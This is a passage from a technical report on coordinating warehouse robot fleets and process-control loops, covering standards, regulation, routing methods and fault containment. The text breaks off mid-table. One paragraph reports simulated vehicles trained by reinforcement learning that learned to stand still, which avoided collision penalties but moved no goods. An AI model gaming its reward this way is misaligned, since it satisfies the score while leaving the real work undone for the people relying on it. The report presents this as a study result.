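International standards make the integrator mainly responsible for finding dangerous interactions before startup. ISO 10218-2:2025 covers industrial robot applications and the cells around them, so the integrator must consider the finished installation as well as the robot arm. ISO 11161 covers machines that an integrator combines into a larger system. Both standards are meant to protect people, not output. ISO standards are not laws, but contracts can require them, and companies can use them to support a claim that they have followed the law.

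These standards work best if one firm knows it is the integrator. Suppose the distribution centre's owner bought Fleet B two years after Fleet A, and its own staff connected the two managers. The owner would have done the integrator's work, perhaps without realising that anyone should have assessed the shared aisle.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), will apply from 20 January 2027. It replaces a directive that has set the rules for machines for nearly 20 years, according to Murphy (2026) in *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated*. The regulation treats several machines as one if somebody has arranged and controlled them to work as a whole for the same purpose. Whoever puts such an assembly together counts as its manufacturer and must assess its risks.

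A robot arm and a conveyor under one controller clearly form an assembly. It is less clear whether two fleets with separate managers do, because they share an aisle and process the same orders but nobody controls them as one machine. If they do not count as an assembly, both suppliers could complete their paperwork without assessing how the fleets interact. The owner would still have an employer's duty to protect its workers from injury, but that duty does not cover jams that injure no one.

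The EU AI Act also covers some AI in machines, but most of its requirements for high-risk AI no longer apply directly to machinery since *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* took effect in summer 2026. *Articles 2 and 3* of that regulation require the European Commission to add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Until matching standards for machinery exist, manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act to show that they comply.

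Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, object that this leaves workers' protection uncertain for two years, because standards cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee. They give the example of a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person and does not brake, with no record to show whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. Eurogip's more neutral *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* describes the aim as reorganising the obligations, not removing them, but adds that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

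The AI Act requires the technical documentation for a high-risk system to describe how the system interacts with other AI systems, where this applies. Article 72 also requires the provider to monitor the system after sale and, where relevant, to analyse these interactions. The Commission must reflect Article 72 in the new machinery rules, so a similar duty may apply in factories by 2028. But each provider would monitor only its own product, after the plant had started up.

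The high-risk rules for machinery also apply only to AI that is a safety component or is itself a product covered by the Machinery Regulation. Software that stops a robot when a person is in its way could qualify. The order-release optimiser and the stock program probably would not, even though they can help jam the whole hall.

The voluntary guidance from CISA and its partners covers reliability and production as well as safety. It advises operators to list their AI components and everything that relies on them, to test new AI for delays and compatibility with existing equipment, and to agree with suppliers and integrators on who is responsible for what. It notes that current AI standards mostly suit office computing.

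None of these rules explicitly requires anyone to test separately approved AI systems together before start-up, at the fleet sizes and traffic levels the plant will use. An integrator may run such tests as part of a general risk assessment, but only if the risk of injury seems to justify them.

Lawmakers could defend this gap where only output is at stake. A jam mostly costs the operator money, so the operator already has a reason to prevent it, and compulsory tests would be expensive for small plants. This defence is weaker if a plant makes something people urgently need, such as medicine. It also fails for the technician in the aisle, because the missing information that delays orders can also endanger people.

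### When a supplier updates its model

Approval applies to the product as assessed, but suppliers keep updating their software. According to Nemko's *EU Machinery Regulation*, a change needs a full new assessment if the original manufacturer did not foresee it and it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. Whoever makes the change then counts as the manufacturer. Similarly, the AI Act lets providers of learning systems make changes without a new assessment if they described those changes in the first one.

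A planned update can therefore pass through both sets of rules even if it changes how two products interact. Suppose Fleet A's robots wait 20 seconds before they back away from an obstacle, and Fleet B's wait 30. The difference prevents them from moving back and forth together. Fleet B's supplier then shortens the wait to 20 seconds because this made deliveries faster in tests on a floor without other fleets. The update creates no hazard in Fleet B alone, so its supplier has no reason to repeat the assessment, and Fleet A's supplier does not know about the change.

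The guidance from CISA and its partners recommends contracts that make suppliers explain the AI in their products and let the operator decide when to switch AI features on or off. Suppliers should also warn customers if they learn that their AI may give bad advice or take inappropriate action. A shorter waiting time would hardly count as either, so the operator would need a stricter contract, one that could require notice of every change in behaviour and let the operator keep the old version until somebody has repeated the joint simulation.

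Without that simulation, the operator would have to rely on experience from the floor. If Fleet B's supplier released an update every month, each version would run for about 30 days. A jam that occurred on 3 per cent of days would have a 40 per cent chance of not appearing before the next version arrived.

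## Which kinds of coordination prevent these failures, and what do they cost?

Fleet B's shorter waiting time caused trouble because only luck had kept the two fleets from backing away at the same time. A written rule about which fleet moves first would have kept working after the update. Such a rule is the least demanding kind of coordination. At the other extreme, one program plans the route of every robot or the movement of every valve. This prevents more failures, but it takes more data and computing, and suppliers have to let somebody else control their machines.

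### Fixed priorities and one-way lanes

A fixed priority rule sets in advance which robot goes first. In the invented distribution centre, Fleet A's robots could always give way to Fleet B's, whose loads are closer to shipping. When robots from the two fleets met in front of a shelf, the Fleet A robot would wait while the other passed, instead of both backing away and returning together. The robots only need a way to recognise each other, so the rule keeps working when the network fails.

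Giving one fleet priority at crossings delays the other fleet's robots. If Fleet B has priority and one of its robots passes a crossing every 8 seconds, a Fleet A robot that needs 10 seconds to get across is stuck until the traffic thins out. Programmers can raise a robot's priority the longer it waits, but then the other fleet needs a message with the waiting time.

Priority alone also fails if the robot that should give way has nowhere to go. A planning method called priority inheritance with backtracking handles this case. The robot in the way takes on the priority of the robot behind it, so it can make the next robot move, and so on. If the last robot has no free square, the first one tries another direction. *DeepFleet* (2025), a paper from Amazon's robotics division, lists this method among those that were most successful for warehouse fleets until recently.

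One-way lanes prevent head-on meetings but can make robots drive farther. Suppose parallel aisles are 40 metres long and 3 metres apart, with traffic in alternate directions. A robot has just put down a shelf 10 metres into an aisle, and its next shelf is 5 metres behind it. The robot would drive 5 metres if the aisles were two-way, but with one-way aisles it drives 81: 30 to the end, 3 across, 40 back along the next aisle, 3 across again and 5 to the shelf. Such detours may partly explain why layouts with one-way aisles performed worse overall in the simulations that Müller reports.

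Both rules suit small fleets with floor to spare, and fleets that cannot exchange messages at all.

### Reserving space and time

A reservation gives one robot sole use of a piece of floor until it leaves. VDA 5050, the German recommendation for messages between robots and a fleet manager, includes a procedure for this, which VDA calls a release zone:

1. Before it reaches the zone, the robot asks for access.
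2. The fleet manager grants the request, queues it or rejects it. A grant can carry an expiry time.
3. If no answer arrives in time, the robot stays outside.
4. While it is inside, the robot keeps reporting that it holds the permission. It deletes the entry once it has left.
5. If the fleet manager withdraws the permission, it must treat the zone as occupied until the robot confirms.

The last step guards against lost messages. Without it, the fleet manager could send a second robot into the zone while the first was still driving there without having been notified that its permission had ended. A robot may still be inside the zone when its permission expires. It then reports a warning and behaves as the operator specified for that zone.

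Robots at the four-square crossing described earlier can avoid deadlock without reserving every square in advance. A lighter method is to number the squares and have each robot reserve the ones it needs in ascending order. If the numbers run anticlockwise from the south-west, the eastbound robot needs squares 1 and 2, the northbound robot 2 and 3, the westbound robot 3 and 4, and the southbound robot 4 and 1. Only the southbound robot has to change its behaviour, by reserving square 1 before it enters square 4. A ring of waiting robots cannot form, because each robot in it would be waiting for a higher-numbered square than the one it holds, and the numbers cannot keep rising all the way round. This assumes the aisles beyond the crossing have room.

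The drawback of reserving floor space is that other robots can't use it even when it's empty. A robot driving at 1.5 metres per second takes 20 seconds to pass through a 30-metre aisle. If it reserves the whole aisle, at most 180 robots an hour can use it. If the operator divides the aisle into six equal sections, robots going the same way can follow each other every 3.3 seconds, or up to 1,080 an hour. But then two robots can enter from opposite ends and meet in the middle, so the software also has to reserve the direction of travel.

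Planners can also reserve sections for particular seconds, which lets robots pass close behind each other without stopping. The tighter the time slots, the more often a late robot misses one and delays others.

Reservations work best where fleets meet at a few known points. Where fleets compete for every square of the floor, the order in which the software grants requests matters more than how the fleets make them.

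### Common message formats

Robots from different makers can only make reservations if their messages follow the same format. Three standards now cover this.

| Standard | Current version | What it connects | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| VDA 5050 | 3.0.0, March 2026 | Robots and one fleet manager | Routing, priorities, congestion, deadlocks |
| MassRobotics | 1.0, May 2021 | Robots from different makers, which share their status | Assigning tasks, managing fleets |
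| ISO 21423 | First edition, October 2026 | Robots, fleet managers, other machines and business software | Navigation, safety requirements |

MassRobotics, a Massachusetts non-profit, kept its standard simple so that every company could adopt it. *MassRobotics Publishes Interoperability Standard for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Demaitre, 2021) described sharing status information as a first step. The next step was to be version 2.0, which would include messages about missions to stop too many robots from choosing the same best route at once. Robotics 24/7's *MassRobotics, Partners Demonstrate Interoperability Standard at AMR and Logistics Week* reported that the partners would leave other features to fleet management software. Choi dates that announcement to 2022, but MassRobotics does not seem to have released the new version.

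Daniel Theobald, who created the MassRobotics standard, now works with the company 3Laws on a framework in which robots also state what they are trying to do. According to TechNewsWorld, the proposed protocol has five core items: location, speed, direction, health and availability for tasks. Suppliers would not have to reveal their control software. The group still has to agree on a vocabulary of tasks broad enough to cover all kinds of robot and small enough for companies to implement.

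Version 3.0 of VDA 5050, which VDA (2026) announced in April, is the first to account for robots that plan their own paths. In some zones, such a robot must send its intended path to the fleet manager for approval. It can submit several alternatives at once and choose among those the fleet manager approves.

All of these are message formats, and they don't determine which robot goes first. If two robots reach the mouth of an aisle together and both request access, VDA 5050 lets the fleet manager grant it to either, and two separate fleet managers could each grant it to their own robot. Adding intent to the messages doesn't resolve the conflict, because both robots can accurately report that they are about to enter the same aisle.

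With Open-RMF, an open-source traffic system, robot fleets post their planned routes to a shared schedule. When two routes clash, the fleets propose alternatives and the software picks a combination of them. Its developers found that somebody must also decide what happens when the fleets fail to agree.

A common format still leaves a lot of integration work. KIT's *What is the VDA 5050?*, from the institute that leads the technical development, calls the recommendation a toolbox, and integrators still have to add each type of robot to the system. VDA notes that people configure the robots and the fleet manager by hand during set-up, and that major new versions are usually incompatible with old ones. Standards are therefore most useful in plants that run many makes of robot and replace them often.

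Two suppliers can also link their products directly. Automation World's *Ambi Robotics, Pickle Robot Company Integrate Robotic Systems* (2026) reported such a link in June between Pickle's robots, which unload trailers, and Ambi's, which sort and stack packages. The companies want to show how warehouses can combine specialised machines.

Machines that work one after the other are the easiest to coordinate, because they share a queue of boxes rather than floor space. Suppose an unloading robot delivers 600 boxes an hour and the stacking robot behind it handles 500. A conveyor with room for 50 boxes fills up in half an hour. The two suppliers need to agree on one rule, such as pausing the unloader when the conveyor holds 40 boxes and restarting it at 20. But their agreement doesn't bind a third supplier, and a plant with ten systems would need up to 45 agreements, one for each pair.

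### Planning all the routes together

A joint planner works out the routes of all the robots as a single problem. One well-known method, conflict-based search, starts from separate routes and repairs them:

1. Plan the shortest route for each robot as if it were alone.
2. Find a place and time at which two routes clash.
3. Make two versions of the plan. Ban one robot from that place at that time in one version, and the other robot in the other. Replan only the robot with the new ban.
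4. Take the cheapest version found so far and return to step 2. Stop when the cheapest version has no clash.

For example, suppose squares P, Q and R lie in a row from west to east, with S north of P and T north of Q. Robot 1 has to go from P to T, and Robot 2 from R to P.

| Plan | Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Total steps | Clash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest separate routes | P, Q, T | R, Q, P | 4 | Both in Q after one step |
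| Robot 1 banned from Q at that time | P, S, T | R, Q, P | 4 | None |
| Robot 2 banned from Q at that time | P, Q, T | R, wait, Q, P | 5 | None |

The search chooses the 4-step plan, in which no robot waits. A fixed rule that Robot 1 goes first would have produced the 5-step plan.

Conflict-based search always finds an optimal plan if it has enough time. Two robots cannot both be in Q at once, so every workable plan obeys at least one of the two bans, and the split never discards a workable plan. The search always continues with the best version left, so no better plan can remain when it stops.

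The method can be slow because each clash can double the number of versions, so 20 clashes can produce about a million. Müller tested it with only four robots and a one-minute limit. It solved 83 of 100 problems in an open warehouse layout, but only 33 of 100 in a layout with dead ends.

Faster methods give up the guarantee. In prioritised planning, the software plans one robot at a time and treats those already planned as moving obstacles. If Robot 1 plans first and happens to choose Q, Robot 2 has to wait. Large neighbourhood search starts with any usable plan and improves it by replanning a few robots at a time. According to *DeepFleet*, such planners often work well with simplified robots but have trouble with large fleets once the model includes how real robots accelerate and turn.

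Joint planning makes most sense for a large fleet from one supplier in a crowded building. With several suppliers, each would have to give up control of its fleet's routes, and the planner would still need data on every forklift and pedestrian on the floor.

### Moving several valves as one

Process engineers have two established ways to coordinate control loops, and the methanol column described earlier can illustrate both. Adding one unit of reflux to that column raises the top reading by 12.8 and the bottom reading by 6.6. Adding one unit of steam lowers the top reading by 18.9 and the bottom reading by 19.4.

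A decoupler is a small calculation between the controllers and the valves. Whenever the top controller adds one unit of reflux, the decoupler adds 0.34 units of steam, which cancels the change at the bottom. For every unit of steam the bottom controller adds, the decoupler adds 1.48 units of reflux (18.9/12.8), which keeps the top reading unchanged. Once the column has settled, each controller affects only its own measurement. An engineer can then tune either one without considering whether the other is running.

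The cancellation is only as accurate as the numbers used to calculate it. In this column, the corrected effect of reflux on the top is about half the original effect, so a small error does little harm. In the column with a relative gain of 35, an error of about 3 per cent would eliminate the corrected effect. A decoupler also stops working when a valve reaches its limit, because the matching move is no longer possible.

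Model predictive control handles such limits. At each step, a program uses a model of the process to predict how the readings would respond to different sequences of valve movements. It chooses the sequence with the lowest score within the valves' limits, carries out the first move, takes new measurements and starts again. A simple score is:

sum over the coming steps of (top error)² + (bottom error)² + weight × (valve movements)²

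Suppose the top reading is 1 unit too low, the bottom reading is correct and the steam valve is already fully open. A separate top controller would add 0.078 units of reflux, which corrects the top but pushes the bottom 0.52 units off target. If the score ignores valve movements, a predictive controller would add 0.062 units, leaving the top 0.21 too low and the bottom 0.41 too high. If the top product matters more, the engineer can give its error a larger weight. Separate controllers don't balance the two errors this way, because each responds only to its own.

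Predictive control needs a model, which somebody has to build and update when the equipment changes. It is therefore easiest to justify where the loops interact strongly, valves often reach their limits and a small improvement in quality is worth a lot of money. A decoupler is enough where the coupling is moderate and the gains are steady. Separate loops are enough where the relative gains are close to 1 and one-way disturbances are small.

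### Coordination that robots learn

Engineers can train robots to coordinate instead of writing the rules themselves. Müller trained four simulated robots on a grid with two reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and IMPALA. A robot gained half a point when it first reached its goal, lost a point for every collision, and gained a point when all four stood on their goals at the same time.

Müller compared three ways of training robots. A central learner used a view of the whole grid to control every robot. Separate learners each trained on one robot's experience. In joint training with separate execution, all the robots trained one shared policy, but each then acted on its own view of the nearby squares. Joint training learned fastest in the warehouse layouts. The central learner failed there, perhaps because four robots with five possible moves each have 625 combinations of moves at every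 step.

Müller then compared the jointly trained policies with two search methods, conflict-based search and MA-A*. In MA-A*, the robots search for routes as they go, without a complete plan in advance. The table shows how many of 100 random problems each method solved within a minute.

| Layout | MA-A* | Conflict-based search | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open warehouse blocks | 100 | 83 | 96 | 90 |
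| Blocks with dead ends | 23 | 33 | 100 | 88 |
| Fishbone aisles | 44 | 80 | 94 | 98 |
| Production hall | 34 | 77 | 97 | 93 |

Learning helped a lot in the confined layouts but hardly at all in the open one, where a plain search solved everything. The learned routes were longer. In the open layout, the median solution took 22.5 steps with PPO and 18 with conflict-based search.

Müller concludes that learned coordination beats rule-based methods in crowded settings. However, this table compares the learned policies only with search methods, not with one-way aisles or a good reservation rule.

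The policies also depended on conditions similar to those they were trained in. In the open layout, PPO kept a high success rate with up to eight robots but failed completely with more than seventeen. A PPO policy trained only on the production hall solved 34 per cent of problems across all four layouts. With the same amount of training split between the production hall and the fishbone layout, PPO solved 58 per cent. Müller trained each of these policies only once, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

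A test in commercial plant-simulation software was less encouraging. Vehicles on single-lane tracks lost a point for a collision and 0.01 points per second for each idle station. With many settings, they learned to stand still, which avoided collisions but moved no goods. The average score was around −20, which matches a loss of 20 points for two stations idle for 1,000 seconds. The best setting in the final search for two vehicles reached only −16.9.

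Amazon has far more data to learn from. When it deployed its millionth robot, it announced that its DeepFleet model would coordinate robots across its warehouses and improve their travel time by 10 per cent. The technical paper, *DeepFleet*, measures how well four models predict what a fleet will do, rather than any improvement in travel time. Amazon's researchers trained the models on records from working warehouses and tested them on seven days of traffic from seven floors.

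The best model overall uses only information about each robot's surroundings, including its 30 nearest neighbours. Its predicted positions over one minute were off by 8.7 metres on average, even after correcting for differences in timing. Its estimate of the share of time robots lose to congestion was off by 3.4 per cent. A model that treats the whole floor as an image was off by 187 per cent on the same measure, although it has about nine times as many parameters.

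A good congestion forecast could help a planner send robots elsewhere before a jam forms. The paper lists congestion forecasting and adaptive routing as intended uses, but the researchers were still developing applications for the warehouses at the time, so it doesn't test the 10 per cent claim. Shorter average trips also wouldn't prove that jams had become rarer, because a rare collapse hardly changes an average.

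### Does coordination make a plant more fragile?

The classic reason for doubt comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, whose *Normal Accidents* (1984) argues that a system that is both complex and tightly coupled will eventually have a serious accident, however careful its operators are. A system is complex if its parts affect each other in ways operators do not expect or cannot see, and tightly coupled if its steps follow each other quickly, in a fixed order and with little slack. Extra safety devices can make matters worse, because they add parts and connections that nobody fully understands. The 2025 AWS outage fits this description, since it started with extra copies of a program that AWS ran for reliability.

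Perrow also argued that a plant that is both tightly coupled and complex needs two incompatible kinds of control. It needs central control because tight coupling leaves no time for discussion, and local control because, in a complex system, only somebody close to an unexpected problem can work out what is happening.

A central planner can easily make a warehouse more tightly coupled, because robots that used to run independently now wait for the same program, and because it improves throughput partly by removing slack. In a hypothetical warehouse that runs 5,000 hours a year, a planner that works 99.5 per cent of the time is down for 25 hours. If the fleets used to lose half an hour a week to jams, a planner that prevented every jam would replace 26 hours of jams a year with 25 hours of standstill, and the warehouse would also bear the cost of the planner. Long stops may also be worse than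 short jams, because orders are more likely to miss their deadlines.

Systems that share a space or a process are coupled even without coordination, and the coupling is then harder to see. Two fleets in one aisle can block each other whether or not they exchange messages, and a steam valve affects the top of a distillation column whether or not a decoupler compensates for it. The objection that coordination adds coupling is stronger against designs in which nothing can move without a central controller, but engineers have several ways to avoid those designs.

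Process plants usually coordinate their controllers in layers. A predictive controller sets targets, and simple local controllers hold the process to them. If the predictive controller fails, the local ones keep using the last targets, and the plant runs less efficiently but stays under control. This works only if the local loops are stable without the layer above.

Warehouses can do the same with local rules. A joint planner suggests routes, but each robot enters a square only if it has reserved it. In simulation, Amazon's researchers pair their best prediction model with a rule that makes a robot wait if it cannot reserve the squares it needs. If the robots ran a similar rule themselves, and it kept the invented hall at 60 per cent of its output while the planner was down, the yearly loss would fall from 25 hours' worth of output to 10. This works only if the reservations don't depend on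 the planner's server. Under the VDA procedure, robots that get no answer stay outside the zone, so a failure of the fleet manager is safe but can stop traffic.

Slack in the schedule is the simplest protection, but adding 10 spare seconds to each robot's two-minute trip cuts the fleet's capacity by about 8 per cent. Managers may be tempted to remove slack because they see the lost capacity in every day's figures but see the benefit only when something breaks.

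Perrow's argument still applies, because layers and local rules are extra parts that can conflict. For example, when a robot leaves its planned route to follow a local rule, the central plan becomes out of date. But Perrow counted most manufacturing as loosely coupled, unlike chemical plants, because a factory can usually pause one step while the others continue. Most warehouse robots can also stop safely where they are. Dense automated storage without buffers loses some of this advantage, so designers have good reason to restore slack before they add a planner.

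### Which plants need which kind?

More coordination is worth its cost only if the machines interfere with each other often enough.

| Plant | Coordination that suits it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Small fleet on an open floor | Fixed priorities, with one-way lanes in narrow places | Waiting and detours |
| Two or three fleets that meet at a few points | Reservations at those points | Floor that stands empty |
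| Many makes of robot, often replaced | One traffic manager and a common message format | Set-up work for every type of robot |
| Hundreds of robots in dense storage | Joint planning above a local reservation rule | Computing, and lower output when the planner fails |
| Crowded layout that rarely changes | Possibly learned coordination, after long trials | New training when the layout or fleet size changes |
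| Process with moderate coupling | Decoupler | Depends on accurate gains |
| Process with strong coupling and valves at their limits | Predictive control above local loops | A model that needs upkeep |

The distribution centre has a hundred robots from two suppliers, and one of its aisles is badly crowded. A joint planner would in theory find the best routes, but both suppliers would have to hand over control. Reservations for the central and side aisles would prevent most of the trouble and cost far less. Both fleet managers would send their requests to one small program, which would grant access to Fleet B first and limit the number of robots inside. The order-release optimiser would also need the queue length, or it would keep releasing orders for an aisle that was already full.

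## How can a fault be contained once it has started?

Reservations can keep two fleets apart, but they can't stop a motor from failing or a box from falling into the aisle. When that happens, the task is to keep the fault from reaching the next system. The oldest method is to stop the machines. This protects people well, but it can spread the disruption to the rest of the plant.

### The emergency stop

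ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), usually called ISO 13850, describes how an emergency stop must work on almost any machine. A single human action triggers it. It overrides all other machine functions except protective ones, such as fire suppression or the release of a trapped person. It stays in force until somebody deliberately resets it, and the reset must not start the machine. ISO does not accept an emergency stop as a substitute for guards and sensors.

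Driverless trucks, which include most mobile warehouse robots, have their own standard, ISO 3691-4. The current edition, ISO's *Industrial trucks* (2023), builds on ISO 13850 and takes precedence where the two differ. According to Pilz, a German maker of safety equipment, it also specifies maximum distances between emergency stop devices. It distinguishes an emergency stop, which a person triggers, from a protective stop, which a device such as a bumper or laser scanner triggers. After some stops, a truck may restart automatically once the cause is gone. The 2020 edition made this depend partly on the free space around the truck, according to TÜV Rheinland's *ISO 3691-4:2020 A Standard for Automated Guided Vehicles* (2021).

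ISO 13850 allows two kinds of stop. Category 0 cuts power to the motors immediately, while category 1 brings the machine to a controlled halt and then cuts the power. In a fleet, either can cause a collision if robots need different distances to stop. Suppose one robot follows 40 centimetres behind another. The robot in front stops within 30 centimetres, but the one behind carries a heavier load and needs 80, so it hits the robot in front.

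*Mitigating Emergency Stop Collisions in AGV Fleets in Case of Control Failure*, a conference talk (Ogorelysheva, 2024), compares three remedies. The first lets the robots follow their routes until they can all stop without colliding, but this delay is a serious drawback if somebody is already in danger. The second uses the existing planner to calculate several alternative sets of routes. The third checks during planning for collisions that stopping could cause.

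A stop also affects machines that keep running. ISO wants people to be able to press an emergency stop button without considering the consequences, so an engineer has to consider them beforehand. Each button normally stops the whole machine, but ISO allows it to cover a smaller area if, for example, stopping all linked machinery could create new hazards or disrupt production unnecessarily. In a bakery, stopping the conveyor inside a hot oven could set the bread on fire.

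Suppose somebody stops all of Fleet B in the invented distribution centre. Filled boxes pile up at the picking stations, so Fleet A's robots cannot exchange their shelves and start to queue back into the central aisle. Downstream, the packing conveyor runs empty. The stop worked as designed, but it has cascaded in both directions.

### Isolating one part of the floor

Ogorelysheva, Howar and Chen (2026), in *No Need to Stop the Fleet*, propose closing off only the area around a fault. This "dead zone" is a rectangle on a grid and covers less than 1 per cent of the floor. Any robot inside it must stay there, because even one that looks healthy might behave unpredictably. Robots outside the zone carry on as before if their routes avoid it, and otherwise follow one of two rules.

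Under simple isolation, a robot whose route crosses the isolated zone drives into it and stops there. This keeps the surrounding routes clear but takes the robot out of service.

Under the detour rule, the robot follows its route until it reaches the ring of cells around the zone. It drives anticlockwise along the ring without stopping, leaves where its old route would have left, and follows the rest of that route. It may then be ahead of or behind schedule, so it could collide with a robot that would otherwise have passed safely. Ogorelysheva and colleagues prevent this by keeping robots far apart from the start. If P is the number of cells in the ring, the rule is:

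P = 2 × (zone width + zone height) + 4

minimum separation = 2P + 1

A zone of one cell has a ring of 8, so robots must always be at least 17 cells apart. The proof compares each robot's actual position with its planned one:

1. After m steps on the ring, a robot could finish the lap in P − m more steps, so it is at most P − m cells from where it joined. Its planned position is at most m cells from the same point. The two positions are therefore at most P cells apart.
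2. After leaving the ring, the robot follows its old route at most P steps early or late. It moves at most one cell per step, so it is still within P cells of its planned position. A robot whose detour would shift it by more than P steps must drive into the zone and stop instead.
3. If two robots should be at least 2P + 1 cells apart and each is off by at most P, their actual distance is at least 1. They can't be in the same cell.
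4. Neighbouring robots could still collide by swapping cells. But the plan has them use the same pair of cells at least 2P + 1 steps apart. If one is P steps late and the other P steps early, the gap shrinks by only 2P steps, which is one too few for a swap.

The proof assumes a single zone away from the walls, robots that all move at the same speed, and messages that arrive instantly. It covers a second zone only if every robot affected by the first has already reached its destination. The model does not include people or forklifts.

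Ogorelysheva and colleagues tested the rules on a simulated 50-by-50 grid, with 30 runs of 1,000 steps for each setting. The zone appeared at a random step between 166 and 333, always on at least one robot's route. The table shows the average number of jobs that a fleet of 15 robots finished.

| Response | Separation, in cells | Jobs with a one-cell zone | Jobs with a 3 × 3 zone |
|---|---|---|---|
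| Full stop | No extra rule | about 50 | about 50 |
| Simple isolation | No extra rule | about 210 | about 210 |
| Detour with proven separation, 2P + 1 | 17 to 33 | 74 | 38 |
| Detour with P + 1 | 9 to 17 | 120 | 75 |
| Detour with half of P | 4 to 8 | 160 | 125 |

The detour saved almost every robot, but the proven separation left room for only about five of the 15 robots to work at once, or two or three with the largest zone. The fleet would lose that capacity every day, even if no fault occurred. This might be acceptable at a remote site where nobody can replace a lost robot, but hardly in a busy warehouse.

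Looser separation improved throughput but did not guarantee safety. At half of P, with 25 robots and a one-cell zone, robots collided in one of 30 runs (3 per cent). There were no collisions at P + 1, but 30 runs per setting could easily miss a rare collision, so P + 1 may not be safe either.

The full stop looks much worse than it would in practice, because the stopped fleet never restarts in this model. The 50 jobs are roughly what the robots had finished before the fault. In an undisturbed run, each robot finishes 14 to 15 jobs, so 15 robots together finish about 0.22 per step. Simple isolation lost about 10 to 16 jobs. A full stop would lose about as many if it lasted 45 to 75 steps and the fleet then returned immediately to normal speed. It would have to last about 660 steps to do worse than the proven detour around a one-cell zone. The model also makes simple isolation look somewhat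 worse than it would in practice, because isolated robots never return to work.

Another problem with simple isolation is that its guarantee against collisions doesn't apply inside the zone, so two robots whose routes cross a one-cell zone would both drive into that cell. The rule would also be dangerous if a technician were in the zone cleaning up a spill. Robots would then have to stop outside, where they could block others.

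### A monitor and a simpler controller

A runtime monitor is a small program that checks a controller's commands, or the state of the equipment, while the plant is running. If a limit is close, it switches to a simple, trusted fallback mode so that a bad decision no longer controls the equipment. The main controller can then be a neural network that nobody has fully verified, provided the monitor and the fallback work without it. EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (2026) similarly calls for safety systems that are independent of the navigation AI.

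The monitor has to switch to the fallback while the fallback still has time to work. Suppose a tank overflows at 100 centimetres. With the inlet valve fully open, the inflow raises the level by 0.8 centimetres a second, while a pump at the outlet lowers it by 0.4. The monitor checks the level every two seconds, and the fallback closes the valve at a steady rate over 20 seconds. In the worst case, the level rises by 0.8 centimetres before the monitor reacts and by another 2 while the valve closes, so switching at 97 centimetres is early enough.

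Now suppose a fault elsewhere makes another safety system stop the outlet pump. The level rises by 1.6 centimetres before the monitor reacts and by another 8 while the valve closes, so the tank overflows. To prevent this, the monitor would have to switch at 90 centimetres. Both safety systems worked as designed, but the engineer who chose 97 centimetres had assumed that the pump would keep running.

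A fallback can also disturb a neighbouring control loop. Holding a valve still effectively switches off the valve's own loop, which can make the neighbouring loop unstable if the pairing has a negative relative gain.

### Limits on change, switching and retries

A rate limit restricts how much a system may change its output at once, so a sudden error reaches the next system as a small change. In the earlier false alarm, the stock program ordered 58 kettles one day and 142 the next, instead of 100 on both. If a limit had kept each day's order within 10 of the previous day's, the program would have ordered 90 and then 100. The centre would have been 10 kettles short, but the supplier would have received almost normal orders.

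The limit slows correct changes as much as faulty ones. If demand really doubled, the program would need ten days to catch up. In a fast control loop, a rate limit can also delay corrections so much that the loop starts to oscillate.

Minimum waiting times keep a system from switching rapidly back and forth. Suppose a monitor replaces a learned route planner with one-way traffic whenever an aisle becomes too crowded. The aisle clears in three minutes, the planner takes over again, and five minutes later the aisle is full. The software would switch about 15 times an hour, counting both directions. If it had to keep the one-way rule for at least 30 minutes, it would switch fewer than four times an hour.

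Switching frequently between a normal controller and a fallback can make a process unstable even if both controllers are stable. Suppose each switch triples the gap between a measurement and its target, and either controller then halves that gap every minute. The gap grows by 50 per cent with each switch if switches are one minute apart (3/2), but shrinks by 25 per cent if they are two minutes apart (3/4). A minimum waiting time before switching can therefore keep the process stable. It should apply only to the return to the normal controller, because a delay in reaching the fallback could be dangerous.

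Limiting retries breaks the feedback loop behind retry storms, a common kind of metastable failure. This matters most when several programs form a chain. If a request passes through three programs and each tries four times before giving up, the server at the end can receive 64 requests for one order (4 × 4 × 4). If only the first program may retry, the server receives at most four.

A plant can also limit repeated requests to a percentage of new ones. The simulated server described earlier can process 35 requests per step and receives 30 new ones. If repeats are limited to 10 per cent of new requests, the server receives at most 33 per step, so even a long queue shrinks by at least two requests per step. Programs then need a safe way to carry on without an answer. For example, a robot waiting for permission to enter an aisle can stay outside, as long as it does not block the exit.

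### Buffers, backups and manual work

Buffer stock between two stages gives people time to repair one before the other stops. The buffer needs boxes in case the earlier stage fails and empty space in case the later one does. Suppose picking and packing each handle 600 boxes an hour, with room for 200 boxes between them. If the buffer is half full, either stage can stop for ten minutes without affecting the other.

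A ten-minute stop in picking empties the 100-box buffer. If picking can run 10 per cent faster than packing, it gains 60 boxes an hour and takes an hour and 40 minutes to refill the buffer. A second stop during that time affects packing sooner because the buffer is only partly full. A buffer also does not protect against wrong data, and it can hide a slow fault until the buffer is empty.

Backups deal with common-cause failures, but not if they share the main system's weakness, as Toyota's did. MIT's *Key Vulnerabilities in the Warehouses of The Future*, which comes from the same research project as the interviews by Rodríguez García and colleagues, suggests keeping copies of the warehouse management system on a local host, on the company's own server and in the cloud. It also recommends network connections from different telecom providers.

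If each of three copies is out of service 1 per cent of the time and the failures are independent, all three are down together for about 18 seconds in 5,000 working hours. If a faulty update or some other shared cause also disables all three for 0.1 per cent of the time, the figure rises to five hours. Adding a fourth copy with the same software would hardly help. Delaying updates on one copy might help more.

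MIT also advises companies to prepare for manual operation if everything else fails. The same study warns that high staff turnover erodes knowledge of how a warehouse works, so after a few years there may be nobody on the shift who has filled an order by hand. Besides a printed procedure, managers would need regular practice sessions and a paper or offline record of where the goods are. Manual work may be impossible in a dense storage grid that people cannot enter.

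### What a stop means to the other systems

A protective action by one system is an unexplained event for the others unless they receive the reason. A stationary robot might move again in three seconds or in three hours, and the right response depends on which. Fleet B's manager therefore needs a message with an agreed meaning, as in this example:

| Why a Fleet A robot has stopped | What lets it move again | What Fleet B should do |
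|---|---|---|
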